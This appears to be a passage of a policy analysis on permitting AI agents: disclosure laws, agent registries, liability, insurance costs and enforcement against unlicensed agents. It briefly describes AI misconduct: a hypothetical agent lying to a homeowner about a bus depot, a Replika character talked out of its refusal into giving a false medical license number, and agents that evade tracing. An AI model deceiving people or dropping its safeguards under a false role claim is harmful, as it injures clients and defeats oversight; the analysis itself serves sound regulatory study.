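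Recent figures are weak evidence either way. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) relays the administration's report that H-1B registrations by large IT outsourcing companies fell by 92 percent, to 2,055. Unemployment among recent college graduates fell from 5.8 to 5.7 percent between September 2025 and June 2026, while the share in jobs that don't need a degree rose slightly. But H-1B workers are too small a part of the labor force for a national rate to reveal much.

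The evidence is clearer on what employers did instead of hiring locally. In 2004 the main H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, combined visa records with data on US multinationals. She found that companies that had depended on the visas expanded abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. They hired about 0.4 employees abroad for each visa they failed to get, and the most international companies hired about 0.9.

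These results apply only partly to AI agents. Growers responded to the cap on bracero workers by buying machines, but employers couldn't respond that way to a cap on the machines themselves. Limiting agents might therefore raise local wages more than limiting immigrants did, particularly since agents, unlike immigrants, don't spend wages in local shops. Protected work would also cost clients more. If an insurance claim costs $1,000 to handle with a person and $100 with an agent, policyholders would pay the extra $900 for each claim that the quota keeps with a person.

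Moving the work abroad, however, would be much easier than it was for Glennon's companies, which needed an office in Vancouver or Bangalore. The claims company needs only a contract with a foreign firm that isn't subject to a quota, and it can send the files the same day. A quota would work best for tasks that must be done on site or signed by a local permit holder. It would barely limit claims processing or copywriting.

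A government could apply a levy to AI work done abroad more easily than it could apply a quota. European businesses that buy services from another country often have to account for the value-added tax themselves, and a government could make them pay a levy on imported AI work in the same way. But the buyer would have to know that an AI agent did the work.

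## Registering agents and disclosing that they are AI

To check an AI agent's permit, clients need to know that they are dealing with an agent, which agent it is, and which company is responsible for it. Several laws already require businesses to disclose their use of AI, but registers that would identify the agent and the company are mostly proposals.

### Telling clients that they are dealing with AI

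Utah Code (2024) required people in regulated occupations to disclose whenever a client was interacting with generative AI. The legislature narrowed the rule a year later. Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires them to disclose this up front only in "high-risk" interactions, which collect sensitive data such as health records or give personal advice that a client could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. Sellers in general must disclose that they use AI only if a customer clearly asks. The state can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation, but not if the AI clearly discloses that it is AI at the start of the interaction and throughout.

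Utah's duty to disclose AI up front falls on an "individual" who provides regulated services, which fits a therapist who uses a chatbot better than a company whose agent replaces the therapist. It also covers only occupations that the state's Department of Commerce regulates, so it leaves out lawyers, whom the state's supreme court regulates. A separate Utah law on mental health chatbots is stricter. According to Gluck's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, these chatbots must disclose that they aren't human before a user gets access, again if the user has been away for seven days, and whenever the user asks. Gluck also notes that the general rule will expire in July 2027 unless the legislature renews it.

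The European Union's rule covers far more. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers must design any AI system that deals directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and the postponement of the high-risk duties did not affect it. A grace period, which ended on December 2, covered only the marking of AI-generated content by older systems.

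In July, the European Commission (2026) published guidelines that apply Article 50 to agents. Under the guidelines, an agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. The second duty is the Commission's interpretation, and a court might not accept it, because Article 50 itself only requires that people know they are dealing with AI.

Under the guidelines, a notice buried in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". Agents that give financial, legal or health advice will probably have to repeat the disclosure during a conversation. But if an employee properly reviews the agent's reply and sends it personally, the client does not have to be told about the AI.

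California's law on bots is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* applies only to someone who uses a bot online with the intent to mislead people about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the message and so win a sale or a vote. A company that lets clients believe its agent is human, but describes its service honestly, probably doesn't break this law. A bill to amend it, *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee that August.

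### How clients react

Disclosing that an agent is AI can greatly change how clients respond. *Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. A chatbot that didn't disclose what it was sold as much as experienced staff. When it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, sales were almost 80 percent lower.

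Medical advice shows a similar pattern. In *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*, Moritz Reis and colleagues (2024) showed about 2,300 people identical answers to medical questions and varied only the stated author. People found the advice less reliable and were less willing to follow it when the label named an AI or a doctor working with AI.

The 80 percent figure is probably too high for today, because few people had talked to a capable AI system when it was measured, and the drop was smaller among customers with more experience of AI. Both studies still suggest that companies have a strong reason to hide their agents. They also show that people were reacting to the label, since the quality of the work was the same, and a client who hangs up on a good agent gains nothing from the disclosure.

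A permit might help because the client would know that someone has tested the agent. But the effect could be small, since the customers that Farronato and colleagues studied cared more about reviews than licenses.

### Registers modeled on company law

To sue someone, a person needs their name and an address where they can receive court papers. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University and co-wrote the suggestion to license agents by sector, starts from this requirement. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that company law solved the same problem for corporations, which are also artificial actors. A corporation has to tell the state who accepts legal papers on its behalf, so a customer with a claim doesn't have to track down the shareholders.

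Hadfield would have legislatures require agents to register too. If the law held users or developers liable for an agent's actions, a public record would link each agent to the person or company responsible. Anyone doing business with the agent would be legally required to check its registration. If the agent broke the rules, the government could revoke its registration, which would act as an "off-switch" because law-abiding businesses would stop dealing with it. Registration alone wouldn't show that an agent is competent, but a legislature could later add standards, including a sector permit.

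Companies could also run private registers, but Hadfield argues that these can settle matters only between their own members and the parties to a transaction. If a builder's agent orders the demolition of the wrong wall and the neighbor's kitchen collapses, the neighbor needs a public register because they never joined the builder's private one.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration:

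1. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that courts and regulators can refer to it.
2. Standard registration records defined attributes of the agent and gives legal protections in return, with limited liability as an incentive.
3. Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the registrant doesn't, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

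The register would run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organization has to control. Werbach expects the protections to attract registrants without a government mandate. That may work for honest businesses, but fraudsters have little reason to want a legal identity. A permission regime would therefore have to require at least basic registration in the occupations it closes, and it could require full registration for work such as moving clients' money.

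### One house sale under the 2026 design

The most concrete design comes from an August 2026 workshop. It would let people trace an agent without publishing the name of its principal (Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu, 2026).

Suppose a hotel company wants to buy six houses on one street. It prefers to stay anonymous because the owners would raise their prices if they knew who was buying. It hires a brokerage whose AI agent negotiates by email. Suppose also that the state, which already licenses human real estate brokers, now issues permits for AI agents that do this work. The hotel company is the principal, and the brokerage is the deployer and holds the permit.

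The agent first registers with an independent registry, which records its link to the hotel company and issues "pairwise pseudonymous identifiers". Like a license plate, such an identifier means little to a passerby but lets the authorities find the owner. In login systems, "pairwise" means that each website gets a different identifier for the same user. If the registry worked the same way, each homeowner would see a different one, and six neighbors who compared emails couldn't tell from the identifiers that they were dealing with the same buyer.

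The agent also files a profile. The first two columns of the table follow the proposal, and the others apply it to the house sale.

| Part of the profile | What it records | Entry for the house-buying agent | What a homeowner should see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | The model, its evaluations and the agent's provider | Version 4 of a named model, with test results | The whole entry |
| Principal | The legal person the agent acts for | The hotel company | That the registry has verified a principal |
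| Authorization | What the agent may do, and who approved it | The hotel company's limit of $400,000 per house, and the state's permit | Whether the offer is within the limit, and the whole permit |
| Additional fields | Details that matter in a particular trade, such as the agent's aim | Buying a home | The whole entry |

One of the homeowners receives an offer of $360,000 and wants to know whether it is serious. The proposal would let her ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask the registry about particular parts of the profile. For a house sale, she would want to ask about the profile. If she asks whether the agent is allowed to make this offer, the registry should answer only yes or no, because the full entry would reveal that the buyer would pay $400,000.

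The permit belongs under authorization, separate from the hotel company's instructions. It might list the brokerage as holder, home purchases in that state as the permitted work, version 4 as the model, and June 30, 2027 as the expiry date. The homeowner, or software working for her, would check these entries against the deal. If the bill of materials now listed version 5, the permit would no longer cover the agent. If the agent started advising her on taxes, it would be working outside the permit's scope.

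The state should write the permit entry itself, and the registry should check the permit's status at every query, because a copy made at registration would still read "active" after a suspension.

Suppose the agent tells her that the city is about to build a bus depot next door. She panics and sells for $330,000, then learns in spring that nobody had planned a depot. Her lawyer finds the identifier in the old emails. The permit names the brokerage, so she can complain to the state and sue the brokerage right away. A neutral third party holds the hotel company's name and releases it only through due process of law, such as a court order. Once the name is released, her lawyer can serve the company with legal papers. The brokerage's logs may show whether the hotel company ordered the lie or the agent invented it, which matters for deciding who pays.

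The permit entry also identifies the deployer. The proposal's standard fields list the agent's provider and its principal, but they include no separate field for the deployer. Without the permit, the lawyer might have found the software company and the hotel company before finding the brokerage that ran the negotiation.

Hadfield and colleagues say their design needs no new law, because industry could adopt it with existing and proposed standards, and checking an agent would be optional. The design could therefore start quickly. But a sector permit needs someone with a duty to check the agent. In a house sale, that could be the company that handles the closing.

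The design also helps less against agents that never register. In the 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face, investigators eventually traced the attacking agents to OpenAI. But Hadfield and colleagues warn that a malicious operator could cover its tracks, or that an agent acting on no one's behalf could run on poorly monitored computers. A homeowner who dealt with such an agent would have only the missing identifier as a warning.

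### Copies, mergers and agents that last a second

The brokerage could run 500 copies of its agent within hours, change some of them, or combine one with another agent. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers to record an agent's ancestry and authorizations through all of this, whether the agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't say what should happen to a permit in these cases, but the permit's purpose suggests some rules.

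Identical copies can share a permit, because one test covers them all. Each copy still needs its own identifier, so that an investigator can tell which one wrote a particular text.

A copy that the brokerage has altered is harder to judge. Changing its greeting shouldn't matter, but a year of learning from past negotiations might. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that model developers signal material changes, such as further training, and that deployers then have the agent's credentials reconfirmed. It also recommends credentials that expire and can't be transferred. An agent with a permit should be tested again after any material change.

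An agent made by merging two others should start without a permit, even if one of the originals had one. Otherwise a company could get an untested mortgage-advice agent into the market by merging it with a tested house-buying agent. The registry should keep the records of both originals, because the new agent may have inherited their faults.

Some agents exist only for a moment. The house buyer might create a helper that looks up recent sale prices and shuts down two seconds later. The main agent could give the helper a credential that covers only that task and points back to its own registration. The record has to outlast the helper, because the homeowner didn't discover her loss until spring.

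*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes registering companies instead of copies, which would avoid much of this. The register would list "A-corps", companies that people own and AI agents run. An agent would sign its messages with a secret digital key, and the other party's software would check the signature against the register within milliseconds. A homeowner could then confirm which company she was dealing with, however many copies it ran. Regulators would still need a record of individual copies to find the one at fault.

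### Privacy and people who have to prove they are human

A register of agents is also a record of what people use agents for. If someone's agent books a fertility clinic, writes to a divorce lawyer and opens a bank account in the same week, the combined record reveals a great deal about that person. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and what identification means for the people the agents act for. For most purchases, a shop doesn't need to know who sent the agent as long as the payment clears.

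Hadfield and colleagues propose collecting little data, limiting who may use it, and requiring more identification only for riskier actions. Similarly, people already need identification to open a bank account but not to pay cash.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes further by proposing a cryptographic proof that a verified person is responsible for an agent, without revealing who that person is. This would protect the hotel company's privacy well, but the homeowner could not sue the company unless someone under a court's control could connect the proof to a name.

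Giving an agent a different identifier for each person also makes patterns harder to spot. If 40 homeowners complain about 40 identifiers, a regulator may see 40 small disputes when one agent is lying to all of them. The regulator should be able to find out from the registry that the complaints concern the same agent, or agents under the same permit, without learning any buyer's name.

People who don't use agents may face checks too. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report by the internet company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from humans. A bank that wants to keep out unregistered agents may therefore ask every visitor to prove that they are a person. If the bank has two million customers and its test wrongly flags 1 percent of them as agents, it locks out 20,000 people. Those without a recent phone or valid identity documents would probably have the most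 trouble.

The fairer default is to put the burden on agents, requiring them to show an identifier before they do anything consequential. An agent could still pose as a person, so a bank will still need to check people before it opens an account or sends a large payment, but it has much less reason to check someone who wants to read its opening hours.

### Progress on standards

Software can already confirm part of what the homeowner wants to know. According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorization to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who authorized it had the right to do so. *AI Identity* (2026) concluded in April that no technical standard covered the whole chain of delegation, from the person who gives an instruction to the last agent that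 carries it out, and that the United States had no federal law on AI identity.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage of working out how to identify AI agents. In February, it asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) which details an agent's identity should include, and whether those details should be fixed or last only for one task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a project to show how identification could work.

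In a blog post based on those comments, NIST warned that many of the security problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. As of early December, NIST is not known to have published a finished standard for agent identity.

The US government has the same problem with its own AI agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

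Flanagan reports that three sessions at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, dealt with identifying agents or tracing what they do. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that digital identity wallets could hold electronic proof of an agent's identity and authorizations. Such a wallet could hold an agent's sector permit.

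In a private effort, the Agent Community Foundation is bidding to run a ".agent" internet domain. Owners who listed their agents there would accept rules on transparency and liability. Esther Dyson, a founding chair of the organization that oversees domain names, advises the foundation and supports its bid. She expects a decision in 2027. If the bid fails, the domain may go to auction, and a company that sells AI tools could set the rules.

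A state can publish its permits before standards groups finish working out signed credentials for agents. Medical boards already run websites where patients can look up a doctor's license, and a similar page could list each AI permit with its holder, its tasks and the model version it covers. The page would help a client who already knows which company she is dealing with, but she would need a signed credential to confirm that the agent in her chat window is the one listed.

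## Assigning liability for a permitted agent's mistakes

A register can show an injured client which company ran an agent, but a court still has to decide who pays. Suppose a telehealth company has a permit to renew prescriptions with an agent it bought from a developer. The agent renews a woman's metformin, a diabetes drug, for 90 days without asking about her kidneys, which have weakened since her last prescription. A physician approves the renewal after reading the agent's summary. The drug causes a dangerous buildup of acid in her blood, and medical bills and lost wages cost her $200,000.

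### Who the patient could sue

She can sue everyone involved at once and let them argue about their shares.

| Defendant | The patient's likely claim | The likely defense |
|---|---|---|
| The physician | A competent physician would have asked for a kidney test | The summary gave no sign of a problem |
| The telehealth company (deployer) | It set up the agent carelessly, and it answers for its physician | It met every condition of its permit |
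| The developer | It sold a defective product | The agent is a service, and the deployer chose its settings |

The client here is the patient, and many states would reduce her award if she hid her kidney disease from the agent. In other work, the client can be a defendant. For example, if a home-care company's bookkeeping agent overstates the company's income to a bank, the bank will probably sue the company first.

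Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. A negligence suit against the physician is a familiar one about what a competent colleague would have done. Suing the companies is harder because software can't be careless in the legal sense, so the patient has to show that the people who built it or set it up were careless. If they all took reasonable care and the agent made a mistake anyway, she gets nothing.

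An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule would help the patient, since the agent did a nurse's job for the telehealth company. But the rule was made for people, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Courts can sometimes hold a company liable on other grounds. In 2024 Air Canada argued, in effect, that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own wrong answer about a refund. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

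Product liability applies to whoever makes or sells a defective product, and sometimes the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The patient could argue that a safer design was available, in which the agent would have asked one more question. That argument is harder to make when the error comes from the underlying model and nobody can say what change would have prevented it. American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. A European Union directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026.

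Strict liability makes a company pay for the injuries it causes, however careful it was. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Renewing prescriptions is unlikely to qualify, so a legislature would have to extend the rule. The patient would then have to prove only that the renewal caused her injury. But the company would also pay for injuries that no doctor could have prevented, and it might protect itself by turning away the sickest patients.

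### The developer as a hidden principal

Agency law governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as brokers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines it with economists' work on the relationship between these agents and their principals, the people they act for. Like a human agent, an AI agent can know things the principal doesn't, have to use judgment, serve other interests, and hand work to somebody else. Principals manage human agents with incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt argues that these might not work for software that makes uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale.

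Another problem, which Lee (2025) identifies in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, is that developers keep an extensive and mostly hidden influence over an agent even while it acts for its user. Suppose the telehealth company told its agent to refer doubtful cases to a physician, but the developer had trained it to finish tasks with as few interruptions as possible. The developer would be partly to blame for the missed kidney problem, yet agency law has no good way to describe its role. Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and would adapt agency law to deal with them. A permit could require the developer to tell the deployer and the authority about such training, because a patient is unlikely to discover it.

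### What a permit changes in court

If the telehealth company had no permit, the patient might not win on that ground alone. In many American states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence if the law aims to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. But courts have often treated licensing laws differently. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a patient said that a chiropractor without a medical license had paralyzed her. New York's highest court ruled that the missing license didn't show that the treatment was careless. The state legislature later made unlicensed medical practice evidence of negligence, which the defendant can try to rebut.

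New York's later rule would suit AI agents even better than people, because a permit test measures the same software that made the mistake, while a doctor's license is weak evidence of how the doctor treated one patient. A court could presume negligence and let the company show that the same version of its agent would have passed the permit test.

A permit probably gives a company only limited protection from liability. Courts generally accept compliance with regulations as evidence of care but not as proof, since regulations often set only a minimum. Violating the permit's conditions could matter more. If they require the agent to ask patients about kidney disease before every metformin renewal, a company that removed the question will struggle to defend itself.

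### Whether a permit should block lawsuits

A legislature could go further and shield permit holders from lawsuits. American law protects the makers of some medical products this way, but not others. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have gone through the FDA's full premarket approval. A year later, in Wyeth v. Levine, it allowed a lawsuit against a drug's maker by a musician who had lost an arm after an injection, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label.

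A liability shield makes the most sense if agents are safer than the people they replace. Suppose physicians would injure 30 patients in 100,000 prescription renewals and an agent injures 10. Patients are better off overall, but all 10 injured patients can sue the same company, using the same logs as evidence. The company might then leave the market, and the injury rate would go back up.

But a shield would leave the woman in the example to bear her own losses. It also relies heavily on the authority's test. In Riegel, the Court said the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application, whereas Legion's system in Utah can start sending renewals without prior review after 250 requests. A shielded company would have less reason to fix faults the test missed, and regulators would lose one way of learning about them.

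A full shield is harder to justify while the tests are this small. A legislature that wants one anyway should pair it with a compensation fund. Congress did this for vaccines in the 1980s. It limited lawsuits against manufacturers and taxed each dose to compensate injured patients, who didn't have to prove negligence. The shield should also lapse if the company hid safety data or ran a version of the agent that the authority hadn't tested.

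### Liability that moves with autonomy

Bressman and colleagues, who proposed licensing AI like clinicians, would shift liability to developers as a system gains autonomy, for example in lower-risk functions. In their comparison in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable when the license is restricted or the function is higher-risk.

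This rule sensibly assigns liability to whoever has control, since a physician can catch the kidney problem only by reviewing the renewal. But it would make supervision unattractive to hospitals and physicians, who would pay for the system's mistakes during the supervised period while the developer gathers the evidence it needs for a broader license. A physician who approves 200 renewals a day would be unwise to accept that liability unless the developer promises to cover the damages.

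The rule is also unclear about the stages in between. In the second phase of Doctronic's pilot, physicians will review renewals after the pharmacy has received them, so they might not catch an error in time. The rule doesn't clearly cover a separate deployer, such as the telehealth company, either. It would be simpler to make the permit holder liable to the patient at every stage, so that the patient always has one defendant named on the permit, and let the holder recover money from the developer or the physician by contract.

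### What Utah's agreement requires

The Utah Office of AI Policy's agreement with Doctronic leaves injured patients free to sue and makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating its system. Doctronic must also cover the state agencies' costs if someone brings a claim against them over the pilot. Within 30 days of the agreement's end, the company must report any injuries and lawsuits. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* calls such agreements "not quite a safe harbor from all liability" and notes that they may include restitution to users.

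The agreement's main sections require Doctronic to have the financial resources to run its system responsibly, but they don't mention insurance. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the company nonetheless has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers the AI system and is meant to hold it to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* suggests that this coverage may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. The policy's limit, which could matter a great deal, is not publicly known.

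### What insurance would cost

An insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the number of tasks times the harm rate times the average cost per harm. Nobody knows the harm rate for AI renewals, so the rates below are assumptions. The agent handles 100,000 renewals a year, and each injury costs $200,000, as in the example.

| Assumed harm rate | Expected injuries | Expected loss | Cost per renewal |
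|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $20 million | $200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $2 million | $20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | $200,000 | $2 |

Doctronic charged patients $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, the expected loss alone would be $20 per renewal, five times the fee. The fee would cover that loss only if the harm rate were no higher than one in 50,000, and Utah's tests are far too small to establish that. Even if Legion completed both stages without an error, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.24 percent, which corresponds to an expected loss of $480 per renewal.

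Real premiums could be much lower, because insurers pay only when someone files a claim. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2 percent of patients injured by negligence filed one. If only 2 percent of the patients in the middle row filed claims, the cost would fall from $20 to 40 cents. The agent would injure just as many people, but the company would have little financial reason to improve it.

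When every copy of an agent shares the same errors, an insurer must have much more money available, even though the expected loss is unchanged. For example, two agents might each injure an average of ten patients a year. The first makes independent mistakes, so in 99 years out of 100 it injures no more than 18 people. The second has a 1 percent chance each year of a fault that injures 1,000 people, and otherwise injures nobody.

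Let L be the insurer's expected payout, C the largest payout it prepares for, r the yearly cost of keeping a dollar in reserve, and N the number of tasks. Before overheads and profit, the premium per task is (L + r × (C − L)) / N. In the table, r is 5 percent and every injured patient is assumed to file a claim.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared fault | Shared fault, with a $5 million policy limit |
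|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payout (L) | $2 million | $2 million | $50,000 |
| Largest payout prepared for (C) | $3.6 million | $200 million | $5 million |
| Premium per renewal | $20.80 | $119 | $2.98 |
| Payment to each patient in a bad year | $200,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 |

Only the policy with the $5 million limit fits within a $4 fee, and in a bad year it would pay each patient 2.5 percent of her losses. If an authority requires insurance without setting a minimum limit, companies will buy this policy. The minimum should depend on how many clients one fault could injure before somebody stops the agent. Early detection would therefore make insurance cheaper. If monitoring caught the fault after 10,000 renewals, the fault would injure about 100 people and cost $20 million.

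Insurers could spread the risk across several agents, though less effectively than usual, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. American nuclear operators cover rare, very large losses by each buying private insurance and agreeing to share any costs above what it covers. Developers of permitted agents could do the same. The surety bond that Werbach would require for full registration has the same weakness as the cheap policy, because it pays only up to a fixed sum.

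### Companies run by AI agents

*How to Count AIs* proposes the A-corp, a company run by the agent itself, which the patient could also sue. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its agents use, and a court could take those assets.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same three scholars, compares the agent to a Walmart employee who goes rogue. The law holds the employee liable, but not necessarily the shareholders, because the employee is best placed to prevent the harm. Agents need computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the risk of losing it should discourage them from causing harm.

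The proposal tries to give agents something to lose, just as doctors can lose their livelihoods. This might work for an agent that plans months ahead and manages its own budget, but it would not affect a scripted renewal system, which doesn't take lawsuits into account. The argument also rests partly on developers being unable to reliably control what agents aim for, which makes it hard to predict how an agent would respond to a fine.

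Shruti Rajagopalan thinks the debate about legal status misses the problem of enforcement. Rajagopalan's paper, presented in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but with human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. The paper finds that all five liability doctrines it tests fail when an agent has no identifiable developer or deployer. Making that agent a legal person would let a patient name it in a lawsuit, but there would be nobody to question and no money to collect. Rajagopalan would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars, including registration, proof of the ability to pay, and a way to suspend the activity.

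This objection is convincing, and a permission regime can meet it by issuing permits only to deployers that a court can reach.

### The bills in Delaware and Argentina

Delaware is considering a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that the AIC would create "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state.

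The owner would not have to pay the AIC's debts unless the owner gave it too little capital or used it for fraud or willful lawbreaking. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports another exception, for activities that the owner allowed and should have known were outside the company's stated purpose.

The June draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) has one provision worth copying, a presumption that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its acts. An AIC accused of fraud would therefore have trouble arguing that software has no intentions.

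The draft would also work partly as a permit system. Applicants could ask for exemptions from licensing requirements, but the agency that enforces a requirement could refuse. AICs could test their services only with other organizations, because the draft's definition of a customer excludes individuals. The woman in the example couldn't hire an AIC herself, though a clinic could perhaps hire one to process her renewal.

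The weak point is that an AIC may not have enough capital to pay for the injuries it causes. The secretary of state would set a minimum, and the AIC would also need enough capital for its line of business. An AIC with $1 million could pay for five injuries like hers, but a shared fault could cause 1,000. The owner might lose the liability shield for providing too little capital, but it may be hard to say how much was enough until after the fault appears.

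WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries about "outsourcing liability." Patibanda-Sanchez says the state isn't trying to shield liability, but the draft would shield the owner. In October, James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware for documents and warned that federal legislation could follow. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced the bill. WHYY expects lawmakers to consider it when they return in January.

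Argentina's government went further in a bill it sent to Congress on May 29, 2026, which would allow companies run entirely by AI agents. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, such a company would pay for harm its agents cause and would carry the word "Automatizada" in its name. But the bill didn't require a register or disclosure of the owners, so a victim might never learn which company to sue.

In August the government retreated. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, said these companies would need a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). But that "person" could be another company, so a victim might still have to search through several companies to find a human. The Senate wasn't expected to vote before mid-September, and no vote is known as of early December.

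### States that deny AI personhood

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024. A 2025 Ohio bill would also bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies, but it is not known to have passed.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart. On this view, a legislature could let an agent's victims collect from its assets without giving the agent any other rights. A flat ban on AI personhood rules out this compromise. It also might not keep out a Delaware AIC, because the legal person would be the company, not the AI that manages it.

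These bans don't prevent a state from issuing permits, because a company can hold them, as in Utah.

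## Enforcing the permit against unlicensed agents

Permit conditions bind only companies that apply for a permit. A company that never applies can charge less for the same work because it skips the tests and insurance. Suppose a state requires a permit for AI agents that prepare business tax returns. A tax firm with 300 clients replaces its three preparers with an agent that has no permit, and tells nobody. The state could try to stop the agent at five points.

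### From the developer to the agent

| Where the rule applies | What is visible there | What that party can stop | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, if it runs the model itself | The firm's requests and the model's answers | The firm's account, or all tax work without a permit | Disguised requests and downloaded models |
| Cloud or payment provider | Who rents computers, or who pays whom | Everything the firm runs or sells | Private hardware, and payments that look like any others |
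| Deployer (the tax firm) | Every return, if it keeps logs | The agent | Firms that break the rule on purpose |
| Buyer (the client) | The return, the price and the firm's credentials | Its own purchase | Clients who don't check or don't care |
| The agent | Its instructions and the client's documents | Its own work, by refusing | Users who give it a false story |

A developer could refuse to do tax work for any account without a permit. But it would have to inspect every customer's requests and track the permit rules for every occupation in every state.

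Relying on the agent to refuse is weaker still. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a character on the companion app Replika that first said it couldn't give medical advice, but supplied a false Pennsylvania medical license number after the user told it that it was a doctor.

In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Cowen and Pearson consider agents that nobody can trace to an accountable person. They suggest starting enforcement with computing power, because no agent can run without it. Cloud companies would demand proof of registration, and businesses could be liable for dealing with unregistered agents. Cowen and Pearson concede that private hardware, stolen credentials and uncooperative providers would leave gaps, so the scheme would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with."

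Enforcement through banks also has a bad history in the United States. Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, recounts it in a reply to that essay. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. The department ended the program in 2017 after acknowledging the harm to legitimate companies. Broughel blames the choice of targets more than the method. Officials used bank supervision because no statute let them go after these businesses directly. Broughel would accept a rule that works openly, through law, against conduct that nobody defends.

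A tax permit would meet only half of that test. The legislature would enact it openly, but many people would defend an unlicensed agent that prepared returns accurately, especially if the permit's real purpose was to protect preparers' jobs. A bank can't tell from a $900 payment whether a person or an agent prepared the return. If banks faced penalties for guessing wrong, they might drop every small tax firm they weren't sure about. Payment companies should therefore be required to act only after a court or the authority has named a seller.

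Broughel also suggests a small fee on each agent transaction, which cloud and payment companies would collect. The fee could deter abuse that depends on huge volumes, as spam does, but it would barely affect a tax agent with 300 clients.

### Making buyers check

Hadfield first proposed registration checks for frontier models, the most advanced AI models, and later extended the idea to agents, so that anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration. Under the original proposal, developers would register their models with the government, and commercial buyers who failed to check a model's registration would face penalties, as employers do when they fail to check that a new worker may legally work.

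The duty would give sellers a reason to register. It would also spread the monitoring across thousands of businesses and reach foreign developers, who would need to register to sell in the country.

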